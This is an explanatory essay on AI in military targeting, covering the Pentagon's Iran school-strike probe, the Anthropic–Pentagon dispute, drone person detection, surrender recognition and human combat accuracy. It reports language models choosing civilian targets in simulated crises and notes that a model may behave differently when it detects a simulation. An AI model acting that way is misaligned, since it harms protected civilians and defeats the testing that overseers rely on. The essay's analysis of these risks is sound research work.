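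The Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation as of 26 November, according to Newsweek. By July the administration had not directly accepted blame, AP (2026) reported. Members of Congress said that the investigating officer had submitted a first version of the findings in April and that Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, had kept it since then, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. Lawmakers publicly demanded the findings on 13 July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*.

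"Overreliance on AI" could describe different failures. Software may have ranked an old database entry highly, or officers may have skipped a slow comparison of images because the software made the target look ready. Neither failure requires a language model. No public evidence shows that Claude proposed the school, and an outdated record could have misled a human analyst just as easily. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want more automation as a remedy, suggesting that software could check targets against services such as Google Maps and send anything odd to a person.

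### Language models in simulated conflicts

Experiments can show more directly how models choose targets. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), Toby Drinkall had three models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, act as decision-makers in 90 simulated multi-turn crises set in three regions. He counted how often the models chose civilian targets and "dual-use" ones, which serve both civilians and the military, and gave each strike a value for its expected civilian casualties.

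All three models breached the principle of distinction by attacking civilian objects, at rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian targets per simulation, nearly four times Gemini 2.5's average of 0.90. The models also accepted more harm as a crisis went on, with the mean casualty value of their strikes rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the later ones.

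These rates are a poor guide to the models that armies can buy in late 2026. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and models have since become far better at following complicated instructions. Drinkall also used the models without modification, while a military system would add its own instructions, databases and checks. A model may also behave differently when it detects that a scenario is simulated.

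The differences between models are more likely to remain relevant. They imply that an army changes its risk of unlawful attacks when it changes its supplier, even if officers type the same orders. The rise over time is also worth testing in newer systems, because a model that behaves well in a single exchange may not after forty. But to decide whether a model should help at all, an army would need to know how its own officers perform in the same scenarios.

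### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Reliability was also central to a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic gave the department looser terms for using its AI model, Claude, than it gave commercial customers. By January 2026 the terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these limits as purely contractual, since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The ordinary meaning of the limits did not rule out using Claude to rank targets for an officer to approve.

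In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. The Congressional Research Service reports that Amodei said autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's leading models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. His objection about weapons was practical, so it would weaken if the models became reliable enough. In an email of 15 January he wrote that Anthropic's proposals came from knowing how its models fail and were not "second-guessing" the department's expertise.

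Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth thought the decision was not Anthropic's to make. According to undisputed evidence in the court's order, he called the company's concerns "understandable" at a meeting on 24 February, but said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree and said that otherwise he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department what it wanted.

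On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Claude was still in use when the war on Iran began the next day.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, gave the department's reasons in a memo of 2 March. He feared that Anthropic could disable the model or change its behaviour during an operation. He also wrote that the company wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain", and later explained that its leaders had talked of the department calling them in real time to ask for an exception. The America First Policy Institute, an allied think tank, made a similar case after the dispute reached court. Thayer (2026)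 argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for the forces that depend on it.

This is a reasonable worry about any essential supplier, because a commander planning an attack doesn't want to be unsure whether the company will cooperate. The department's assurance that the restrictions were unnecessary was less convincing. Officials said that the prohibited uses were already not permitted and that humans stay in the loop for lethal decisions, according to Fox News' *US leverages AI to target Iran’s missile cities*. But Directive 3000.09 lets the department field autonomous weapons after senior review. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Congressional Research Service points out that this need not mean a human in the loop. Anthropic's clause would have restricted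 officials little if they meant what they said, but the disagreement was real if they wanted to keep the option that the directive gives them.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had acted under two different laws. In California, the district court ruled for the company on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. The court also found that the company could not "access, alter, or shut down" a model after deployment, and that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

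The federal appeals court in Washington ruled the opposite way under the other law on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it performing national-security work, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The California finding doesn't fully address that fear, because a company that cannot change a deployed model can still train its next one differently. The department does, however, test each new model before using it.

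Both sides relied on the unpredictability of language models. Anthropic argued that it made Claude unfit to fire weapons without a person involved, while the government cited it as a reason to exclude a supplier it did not trust. "This is a fundamental black box," Judge Neomi Rao said at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The cases concerned the government's treatment of a supplier, so neither ruling settled whether a language model is reliable enough to select people to kill.

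On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. The Pentagon is moving off Claude without waiting for the result. According to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026), Michael said in September that all of the Maven work had moved months earlier, as had about 90 per cent of classified work overall.

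### What other developers allow

On 9 January Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. That leaves developers little room to set their own restrictions.

OpenAI's position looked close to Anthropic's at first. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 27 February that he shared Anthropic's "red lines", according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026). OpenAI then announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. The contract language it published lets the department use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This limit is weaker than it seems because the directive does not require a person to approve each target. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei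 called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He was criticising a direct competitor that had just gained from Anthropic's exclusion, but the weakness is visible in the published wording.

Shortly before the deadline, Elon Musk's company xAI signed an agreement letting the military use its model, Grok, in classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* (2026). Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, but removed that pledge from its published principles in February 2025. By September 2026, Maven's users were working with ChatGPT and Grok. Michael told reporters that the users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok faster than both.

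## What can a machine recognise about a person?

Human-recognition targeting means selecting a target because sensors and software classify it as a person, or as a person of a certain kind. The drone sent to strike any armed person in a square kilometre would work this way. It would have to find human shapes in its camera images, follow them as they moved, and identify which were carrying weapons. Current software can do this when the images are good enough, but detecting that a person is armed doesn't establish whether the law permits an attack.

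### From pixels to a name

A camera turns a scene into a grid of pixels. A detector, which is usually a neural network, searches the grid and draws a box around each thing it recognises, with a label and a confidence score. It learned to do this from thousands of pictures in which people had drawn the boxes by hand. Tracking software links the boxes from one frame to the next. Other programs classify what a person is wearing or carrying, or compare a face with stored faces to find a name.

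| Step | Image detail it needs | Training data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a human shape | Sometimes only a few pixels, especially if the person is moving | Pictures of people from a similar height and angle |
| Track the person | Enough to tell neighbours apart from frame to frame | Video in which someone has marked who is who |
| Classify clothing or a carried object | Enough to show the object's outline or the pattern of the cloth | Pictures of weapons, and of harmless things that look like them |
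| Identify a named individual | A fairly sharp face, or a long enough view of the person's walk | Large sets of faces or walks, plus a stored template of that individual |

Pictures taken from the air can show people in very little detail. *Moving Like a Human* (2026) describes a person tracker that runs on very low-power drone hardware and shrinks each picture to 256 pixels wide. At that size, people in VisDrone, a large public collection of drone pictures, have a median height of 4.1 pixels. If a person is 1.7 metres tall, each pixel covers about 40 centimetres, so a metre-long rifle would fill two or three pixels and could easily disappear into the outline of the body. In the tracker's field footage, people are about 16.5 pixels high. The rifle would then be about ten pixels long, but its barrel would still be much narrower than one pixel. A better camera or a lower flight path gives more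 detail, but a low-flying drone is easier to shoot down.

Thermal cameras help at night, but their images show little of a uniform's colour or insignia. *MQCODet* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) combines a colour camera with a thermal one because colour cameras fail in dim light and thermal cameras fail where the background gives off a lot of heat. However, the same person appears in a slightly different position in each camera's image. This shift matters little for a lorry but more for a person, who may be only a few pixels across in these pictures.

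Identifying a named person is the most demanding step. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) describes software that turns each face into a list of 512 numbers, which a computer can compare with the numbers for known faces. In *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, a briefing paper for the UN talks, Suchman (2016) pointed out that face and gait recognition need a template of the person in advance. Without one, the machine can only match people to a general profile. An army might therefore use face recognition to hunt a known commander, but it won't have templates for most of the soldiers it is fighting.

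### How well detectors see people from drones

Researchers usually score detectors by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 per cent. A detector scores well if it finds most of the objects, raises few false alarms and draws boxes that overlap the hand-drawn ones. A stricter version requires more overlap.

In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) report one of the few public tests on military footage. They ran eight kinds of ready-made detector on 3,316 frames recorded at a military site in France and a testing facility in Norway. The footage is not public, so none of the detectors could have trained on it. When a person filled a box larger than about 96 by 96 pixels, every detector scored at least 58 per cent on the strict measure. For objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels seen from the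 air, none reached 10 per cent.

The strict measure also marks down boxes that fit badly, so a detector that scores 10 per cent has not necessarily missed nine people out of ten. Some detectors lost points for leaving a tank's gun barrel outside the box. The detectors also had no training on military data, which Liezenga and colleagues conclude remains crucial. Even civilian drone pictures helped one detector, whose score on the aerial footage rose from 17.5 to 27.1 per cent on the looser measure after extra training on VisDrone. An army with years of its own drone video could probably do much better, but it would be unlikely to publish the results.

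Objects usually look small from a drone. According to *DroneScan-YOLO* (2026), 68 per cent of the objects in the VisDrone collection are smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. In *End-to-End Real-Time Drone-Based Person Detection Framework Using Deep Learning* (2026), a lightweight detector trained on VisDrone scored 44.8 per cent on the looser measure and 20.3 per cent on the strict one.

Movement makes tiny figures easier to find. The tracker in *Moving Like a Human* uses four frames at a time and corrects for the drone's own motion. On VisDrone, versions without the motion information or the correction did roughly ten times worse. A detector that depends on movement may miss people who are lying still. This could save a wounded soldier's life, but it could also cause a weapon to fire when a civilian is lying beside the target, even if it was supposed to hold its fire near civilians.

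### Telling a rifle from a broom

Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, trained a detector on 1,700 drone pictures with seven labels, one of which was "soldier". Over all seven labels, 62 to 75 per cent of its detections were right (precision) and it found 56 to 67 per cent of the real objects (recall), depending on the kind of image. The "thermal" pictures were ordinary photographs that the researchers had recoloured to look like heat images, so the results are weak evidence of how well the detector would work with real thermal cameras.

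The dataset's larger weakness for use in a weapon is that it has no label for civilians. A detector trained on it can learn that human figures in these pictures are soldiers, and the test cannot measure how often it would mistake a farmer for a soldier.

Research on detecting carried weapons has focused more on false alarms. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* describes a weapon detector trained on 14,336 images, including pictures of hand-held objects that resemble weapons. Flagging one of these objects counted as an error. The detector treats all weapons as a single class because, for surveillance, it matters only that a weapon is present. *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025) adds body position, since a person aiming a gun holds their arms differently from someone holding a phone.

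Both systems are for surveillance cameras, which are usually much closer to people than a drone is. A guard can also walk over and look when the alarm sounds. An army can't judge from their results how well a drone would tell armed villagers from unarmed ones from several hundred metres away.

### Why "person" is not a legal category

Even a perfect detector of armed people would select some people whom the law protects and miss some who may lawfully be attacked. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) explains that civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and that fighters gain protection once they are hors de combat.

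In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a defence of autonomous weapons, Wood (2026) notes that civilians in failed states and civil wars may have to carry weapons. Military medics and chaplains are protected although they belong to the armed forces. On the other hand, people who act as lookouts, carry supplies to a fighting unit or direct mortar fire by mobile phone may be taking a direct part in hostilities, and none of them needs a visible weapon.

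| What the camera shows | A lawful target, if this is | A protected person, if this is |
|---|---|---|
| A man walking with a rifle | A fighter on his way to an attack | A villager guarding his home |
| A man talking on a phone | A spotter directing mortar fire | A shopkeeper calling his family |
| A uniformed figure lying still | A sniper waiting for a shot | An unconscious soldier |
| A uniformed woman running towards the wounded | A soldier rejoining the fight | A medic |

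Suchman argued that the fundamental problem is the lack of any definition of a civilian that can be translated into a recognition algorithm. Additional Protocol I defines civilians as people who are not combatants. She also argued that a machine needs unambiguous instructions, whereas the rules of war rely on soldiers to interpret them in each situation. She said AI had made no progress on the awareness needed to do this.

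That second argument is weaker now, because neural networks learn from examples instead of written rules, and general-purpose models can now describe what the people in a picture are doing. Her point about civilians has held up better, because the examples need correct labels, and nobody can tell from a photograph of a man with a rifle whether to label him "civilian". The answer depends on facts the image doesn't show: what he did that morning, whose orders he follows and where he is going. An intelligence file may contain some of this.

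Where fighters and civilians look alike, soldiers often have to hold their fire until someone commits a hostile act, and Wood suggests that a machine could do the same. It would check whether a person is armed and pointing the weapon at friendly troops or at civilians. It would treat lookouts and people on phones as civilians unless it had conclusive evidence. This is a much safer target profile than "armed person", though a man firing at looters could still match it. It would also make the weapon less useful, because enemy troops could stop shooting whenever a drone came near.

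### Surrender

A soldier can gain legal protection with a gesture, so a machine has to detect and interpret it within seconds. *Twenty seconds to comply* (Sparrow, 2015) was the first full-length ethical treatment of this problem. Sparrow thought that machines might be able to find enemy soldiers, for instance by looking for a body-sized heat signature within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a gun. To recognise surrender, they would also have to detect that the soldiers had dropped their weapons, left cover and raised their hands.

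Surrender signals vary between countries and between kinds of unit. A tank crew, for example, typically reverses the turret, opens the hatches and climbs out. Because the signals vary, Sparrow holds that recognising surrender means recognising intentions. The soldiers must intend to stop fighting and put themselves in the enemy's hands, for the enemy to see this, and to make it so plain that missing it would be negligent.

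Some soldiers will also fake surrender. Feigning surrender to gain an advantage is a form of perfidy, which the laws of war forbid, but a drone that spares everyone with raised hands would invite the trick. Soldiers could put their hands up when it arrived and pick up their rifles when it left. If the drone were programmed to ignore raised hands from soldiers who had done this before, it might kill them when they really meant to surrender. Genuine surrenders are a problem too, because a drone can't take prisoners. Sparrow thinks the soldiers would be entitled to rejoin the fight if no troops came to collect them within a reasonable time. Each side might then suspect every surrender to a machine.

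Wood replies that the law protects a combatant who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender and makes that combatant responsible for being clear, so nobody has to read minds. The accepted gestures, such as laying down arms, also tend to remove the ability to fight. Wood says that machines can reliably recognise such patterns and that some existing weapons already do. The Korean SGR-A1 reportedly could, but it is a fixed gun watching a fenced strip of land, and the task is far harder for a drone flying over a forest.

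Wood is right about the legal test, and some of Sparrow's pessimism is out of date. Sparrow expected machines to have trouble recognising surrender for perhaps several decades, partly because computers were so poor at perception. Software can now estimate body posture, including raised hands, well from a clear picture. Recognition is harder when the picture is poor or the gesture is unusual, such as when a man with a broken arm can raise only one hand, or a group crawls out of a cellar behind a dirty shirt on a stick. The law protects anyone who "should be recognized" as out of the fight in the circumstances, which covers more than the standard gestures.

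How reliable would a machine have to be? Sparrow describes three possible standards:

- It does as well as soldiers actually do in war.
- It does as well as soldiers who make every reasonable effort.
- It almost never attacks anyone who has surrendered.

Someone who cares about the total number of wrongful deaths should accept the lowest standard, since any machine that meets it reduces that number. But someone who thinks each surrendering soldier has a right not to be attacked will want at least the middle standard, because the soldier is owed no less when his enemy sends a machine instead of a person. Sparrow doesn't choose between them.

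Sparrow also considers ways around the problem of recognising surrender. Requiring a person to approve each attack would work only while the communications link did, and the weapon would no longer be autonomous. If the weapon requested approval only in doubtful cases, it would still kill surrendering people whom it had classified with high confidence as not surrendering. Every soldier could carry an electronic surrender beacon, but insurgents would be unlikely to have them, and a soldier who lost his would be in mortal danger if other signals no longer counted. Sparrow prefers to confine autonomous weapons to kinds of warfare in which surrender is rare or easy to detect, such as attacks on submarines and aircraft. This restriction may suit navies, but it would rule out autonomous weapons that target infantry.

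If an army uses such weapons anyway, Sparrow thinks a lot depends on the length of the "leash". On a tight leash, the weapon strikes soon after launch and chooses among a few targets that the operator is already watching, so the operator can check for surrender. On a long leash, it may search for hours, and no person considers whether the soldier it finds has given up. Sparrow thinks a low enough risk might make a long leash acceptable, but his intuition is still that launching such a weapon is wrong.

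### The wounded

Wounded soldiers may be unable to signal at all. Wood points out that a wound alone does not protect them, since an injured soldier can keep shooting. They are protected if the attacker should have recognised, from the information reasonably available, that they could no longer defend themselves. An infantryman clearing a trench, who can hear the screams, is therefore held to a higher standard than a pilot passing overhead. Wood applies the same reasoning to autonomous weapons, for which the standard depends on how close they are and how good their sensors are.

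If the standard is lower for weapons with worse sensors, armies seem to have an incentive to buy them. Wood partly answers this by saying that attackers must find out who is hors de combat as far as they can. But the duty he cites, to choose less harmful weapons, concerns civilian lives, so it does little to protect a wounded soldier.

Some researchers want weapons to detect signs of protection. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) proposes that a weapon should treat visible wounds, surrender or being unarmed as a "passive protective emblem", as soldiers treat a red cross. Its illustrations include images from just before drones dropped explosives on wounded soldiers, which suggest that a camera at that range can show a person's condition. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) started with an easier task and showed a standard detector marking the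 red crosses on a field hospital's tents and trucks. It described recognising surrender and, potentially, people who are hors de combat as ranging "from easy to difficult, but not impossible". An unconscious man may be harder to recognise than a red cross, which is designed to be seen, because he may look exactly like a man who is hiding.

### Why a 95 per cent success rate can mean half the targets are wrong

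In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, 50 are combatants. A classifier that flags 95 per cent of combatants and wrongly flags 5 per cent of civilians would flag, on average, 47.5 combatants (95 per cent of 50) and 47.5 civilians (5 per cent of 950). Half of the people it flags would be civilians, because civilians outnumber combatants 19 to 1.

If *p* is the share of people who are combatants, *c* the share of combatants the classifier catches and *f* the share of civilians it wrongly flags, the share of its targets that are right is:

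*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The invented cases below all assume that the classifier catches 95 per cent of combatants.

| People in the area | Civilians wrongly flagged | Combatants flagged | Civilians flagged | Targets that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 combatants, 950 civilians | 5% | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 50 combatants, 950 civilians | 1% | 47.5 | 9.5 | 83% |
| 5 combatants, 995 civilians | 1% | 4.75 | 9.95 | 32% |
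| 990 combatants, 10 civilians | 5% | 940.5 | 0.5 | 99.9% |

In the town with 50 combatants, the classifier would have to flag fewer than about one civilian in 380 for 95 per cent of its targets to be combatants. The version that was wrong half the time in the town is almost always right at a front line that almost all civilians have left.

*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* objects to critics who treat reliability as a simple measure. The example supports that objection, which applies equally to a manufacturer who advertises a single accuracy figure. The precision that Shuvo and colleagues reported, for instance, depends on the mix of objects in their pictures and would change in a crowded street.

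The last row of the table is also too optimistic, because it leaves out soldiers who are hors de combat. Suppose 100 soldiers are in a trench after a bombardment, with no civilians within miles, and 30 of the soldiers are wounded or trying to surrender. A classifier that recognises uniforms but not a person's condition would flag about 95 of them, including 28 or 29 whom the law protects, so 30 per cent of its targets would be wrong.

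These averages simplify how errors occur in practice. A hoe that looks like a rifle in one frame will probably look like one in the next, so checking the same man repeatedly may not help. Engineers can set the weapon to require a higher confidence score, which usually spares more civilians but also misses more combatants. A rate measured at a test range may not hold in a town where people dress and move differently.

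### Deception

Enemy soldiers will try to evade detection by changing how they look or move. Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds* describes a trial by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Engineers spent several days training a detector on US Marines walking around. They then challenged eight Marines to reach the device undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree.

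Today's detectors learn from far more varied pictures and would be harder to fool with a cardboard box. But the Marines won by doing something missing from the training data, and an enemy can keep looking for such gaps. Suchman observed that opponents in war work hard and ingeniously to defeat assumptions about how they will behave.

If a detector overlooks a soldier, the only result is a missed target. Deception is more dangerous for civilians when fighters copy them, by wearing their clothes or wrapping rifles in blankets. If engineers respond by training the weapon to treat blankets as a sign of a hidden rifle, it will wrongly flag a larger share of civilians, and in a town even a small increase means many more wrong targets. An enemy could also make protected people look like fighters, perhaps to provoke a massacre that would discredit the other side.

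### Unequal error rates

Mistakes may also affect some groups more than others. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-recognition programs. Many wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces, although some showed much smaller differences. Software tends to do worse on people who are rare in its training data, and this can also cause errors in other tasks, such as telling whether a person is holding a stick or a gun. The face-matching results don't show how often a drone would make that mistake.

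The images in VisDrone come from 14 Chinese cities. A detector trained on them may have learned very little about how people in a Sahelian village dress, carry firewood or herd animals. People who use crutches or walking sticks could face a higher risk anywhere, because a long thin object beside a body can look like a rifle from above.

An average error rate can hide differences between groups. Suppose two towns each have 950 civilians, and a weapon wrongly flags 1 per cent of them in one town and 5 per cent in the other. The maker can truthfully report an average of 3 per cent, although the weapon wrongly flags about 10 civilians in the first town and about 48 in the second. People in the second town have no way of knowing that the weapon makes more mistakes about them. An army will discover this before an attack only if it tests the weapon separately on each group it may encounter.

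### Winter and Wood on the law of distinction

Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether these limits make the weapons unlawful. Winter (2020), in *The Compatibility of Autonomous Weapons with the Principle of Distinction*, accepts that machines may now observe and recognise things better than people. But distinction also requires judgement based on awareness of the situation, and he finds machines far more limited in this respect. He concludes that using autonomous weapons with the technology of the time would be incompatible with distinction, and so unlawful.

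Winter may have overestimated how well machines can see. One of the studies he cites is on breast-cancer screening, where the software works from sharp images taken for that purpose. A drone over a battlefield has to deal with smoke, shadows and figures a few pixels high. His doubts about machine judgement, however, date from before language models could discuss a scene or apply a written rule to it. Whether such a model could judge a surrender well enough is an empirical question that a 2020 article can't settle for the systems of late 2026.

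Wood thinks that critics like Winter misread the rule of distinction. The rule binds the people who attack, and it does not require a weapon to tell civilians from soldiers. A bomb can't do that either, yet armies use bombs lawfully by choosing where to drop them. Commanders may therefore use a weapon that recognises people poorly, but in fewer places. Wood accepts that some uses would be unlawful, but he denies that this makes the whole category of weapons unlawful.

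Wood tests this with a hypothetical command centre in a city. Five to ten civilians work there alongside the soldiers, and the target is important enough that up to 20 civilian deaths would be proportionate. The attacker can drop a guided bomb, which would kill everyone inside, or send in a small armed drone that recognises combat dress well and weapons less well. The drone would kill all the soldiers, but also three to five civilians, because it mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. Wood argues that using the drone is lawful because the commander directs it at the command centre, and that the law would forbid the bomb because the drone kills fewer civilians.

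One objection is that the bomb kills the cleaner by accident, while the drone selects him and shoots him. Wood answers that a drone only executes processes, so it can't "attack" anyone in the legal sense, and that the commander who sent it was aiming at the building. He therefore considers the cleaner's death incidental in both cases.

This argument is persuasive about the choice between those two weapons, but it depends heavily on the details of the example. Unlike a bomb, a drone that moves from room to room leaves people time to surrender. Wood's drone kills every soldier it finds by recognising combat dress, so it would also kill soldiers who have their hands up. The command centre is also itself a military objective, so the commander has a lawful target before the drone selects anyone. If the drone is instead ordered to strike any armed person in a square kilometre of farmland, which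 is not a military objective, the only possible targets are the people themselves, and an operator who expects it to mistake hoes for rifles cannot say that he was aiming at something else.

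## Could a narrow system be more precise than infantry?

A weapon that sometimes mistakes a farmer for a fighter could still spare civilians if the soldiers it replaced made that mistake more often. Supporters of narrow systems often call this advantage precision, but the word covers both *accuracy*, which is how closely a shot lands to the point of aim, and *discrimination*, which is how reliably the shooter picks the right target.

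A shooter can hit exactly what they aim at and still kill the wrong person. CNA (2018), a US research organisation that analyses military operations, describes the aftermath of a firefight in Afghanistan in February 2010. American snipers saw a man in a ditch holding something that looked like a weapon. He climbed out still carrying it, and they shot him dead. Afghan police with the snipers then realised that he was a local farmer.

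Engineers can automate aiming a weapon separately from choosing its target. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) lists aiming a weapon, identifying possible targets and selecting one of them as different tasks, any of which a person or a machine might perform. A machine could therefore become better than infantry at aiming long before it became better at choosing targets.

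### How often people hit what they aim at

In *Operational Requirements for an Infantry Hand Weapon*, Hitchman (1952) measured how much accuracy a rifle loses when a soldier fires it. He worked for a research office that Johns Hopkins University ran for the US Army. He had 16 expert riflemen and 16 "marksmen", the lowest qualifying grade, lie down and fire the standard M-1 rifle at man-shaped targets 100 to 300 yards away. Both groups hit reliably at 100 yards. At 300 yards the marksmen missed 76 per cent of the time, whereas the same rifle fixed to a bench would have missed about 4 per cent.

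Almost all the error therefore came from the men. Hitchman calculated that they would have shot nearly as well with a rifle that had twice the scatter. Their aim got worse when they fired in groups of four, and the experts' aim got even worse when targets appeared briefly at unpredictable distances. He expected scores to be lower still in battle, where targets move and shooters are under far more stress. His office had found earlier that bullets struck soldiers' bodies in the same random pattern as unaimed shell fragments.

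Measurements of how accurately people shoot in combat are rare. Salt (2016), in *Small Arms, Small Data*, found only 19 sources with 83 usable figures on shooting accuracy, 22 of them from combat. The others came from shooting ranges, police records, training scores and computer models. Salt converted them all into angles of error. The angle was larger at short range, so being closer to the enemy improved the chance of a hit less than it would have if the angle had stayed constant. Salt's trend line for the combat figures implies that shots scattered by roughly three metres whether the enemy was 25 or 100 metres away.

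Salt considers several explanations, including thick vegetation, targets that appear only briefly, and soldiers firing at the place where they last saw someone. He tentatively attributes most of the effect to hasty shooting under stress. Much of his combat data comes from Australian troops in Vietnam and British troops in Malaya, who fought at close range in dense vegetation, and 42 per cent of the Australian ambushes were in darkness. His figures may therefore be a poor guide to fighting over a trench in open farmland.

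Police records also show how trained people shoot when they are in danger. PolitiFact cites a 2008 RAND study of New York police reports from 1998 to 2006, which found that 18 per cent of the rounds officers fired in gunfights hit the suspect. When the suspect was more than seven yards away, 23 per cent hit. According to *Field Shooting Accuracy Study*, a summary of Donner and Popovich's *Hitting (or missing) the mark* (2019), the pair found reports of 231 police shootings in Dallas between 2003 and 2017 and concluded that officers are "routinely inaccurate" with deadly force. Police mostly fire pistols at very short distances, so an army can't use these rates to predict how its riflemen would do, but they suggest that training doesn't keep people's aim steady when someone may kill them.

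Figures for how many rounds an army fires for each enemy it kills deserve little trust, though writers often cite these huge numbers to make the same point. Salt calls it a folk tale that hitting a man takes his own weight in ammunition, and Hitchman wrote that armies do not usually know precisely how much ammunition they use for each casualty. The figures also include rounds that soldiers fired only to make the enemy take cover. A drone's hit rate counts deliberate attacks on a target, so comparing the two makes soldiers look far less accurate than they are. One of the more useful combat figures in Salt's collection is for trained US snipers in Vietnam, who hit with one shot in six at night, using night sights, at an average range of 148 metres.

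### How often people choose the wrong target

Larry Lewis, an analyst at CNA, has spent years studying how soldiers come to kill civilians. CNA found that about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan came from misidentification, in which soldiers attacked people they mistook for a military target. In the other cases, the target was usually real, and the attack harmed civilians nearby.

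Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, draw on about 2,000 incidents from several wars. They report that the US military had assumed that civilians died only as bystanders, and they think this is why its early efforts to reduce civilian deaths in Afghanistan failed. If an attacker has mistaken civilians for the enemy, a guided bomb is more likely to hit them than an unguided one.

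They distinguish two ways of making this mistake. One is to misread how somebody looks or behaves. In May 2011, US soldiers at a mountain outpost in Kunar province saw four people digging and moving rocks on a nearby ridge. The enemy had attacked the outpost every day for a week. None of the four wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men, and one seemed to have a weapon slung across their back. The commander approved an attack that killed a girl and wounded four other people, all aged 6 to 17. They had been cutting grass for their animals with metal sickles and were using their headscarves to carry it.

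The other way is to attach correct information to the wrong person. For example, a surveillance crew may follow a militant's car, lose sight of it briefly, and then follow a civilian's car without noticing the switch.

Friendly fire shows that good intentions don't always prevent soldiers from killing the wrong people, since almost no soldier wants to kill his own side. CNA attributes 19 of the 109 US casualties in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, or 17 per cent, to American or allied fire. Near Basra, two American pilots noticed something orange on a column of vehicles and wondered whether it was a panel marking the vehicles as friendly. Their controller said there were no friendly forces nearby, so the pilots decided that what they saw was rockets. Their attack killed a British soldier and wounded four.

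None of these numbers shows how often soldiers choose wrongly. The finding that half of civilian casualties came from misidentification, for example, leaves out attacks on the right people and the times soldiers held their fire. Lewis and Ilachinski use a better measure, the share of strikes that harm civilians, but a comparison with machines would need a similar figure for wrong choices alone.

Experiments can isolate the effect of fear. In *Shoot or Don't Shoot?* (2012), Arne Nieuwenhuys and colleagues showed 36 police officers videos in which suspects suddenly appeared and either fired a gun or surrendered. When a device could fire small plastic bullets back at the officers, they shot surrendering suspects more often and their aim was worse. Their eye movements did not change, so the researchers concluded that anxious officers relied more on what they expected to see. A plastic bullet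 is much less frightening than a real one, so the experiment probably understates the effect of combat on someone who has not learned to cope with it.

### The 2006 survey in Iraq

Fear and anger may also make soldiers care less about whom they harm. A US Army Mental Health Advisory Team (2006) surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq.

| Response | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
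| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Had faced an ethical situation in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

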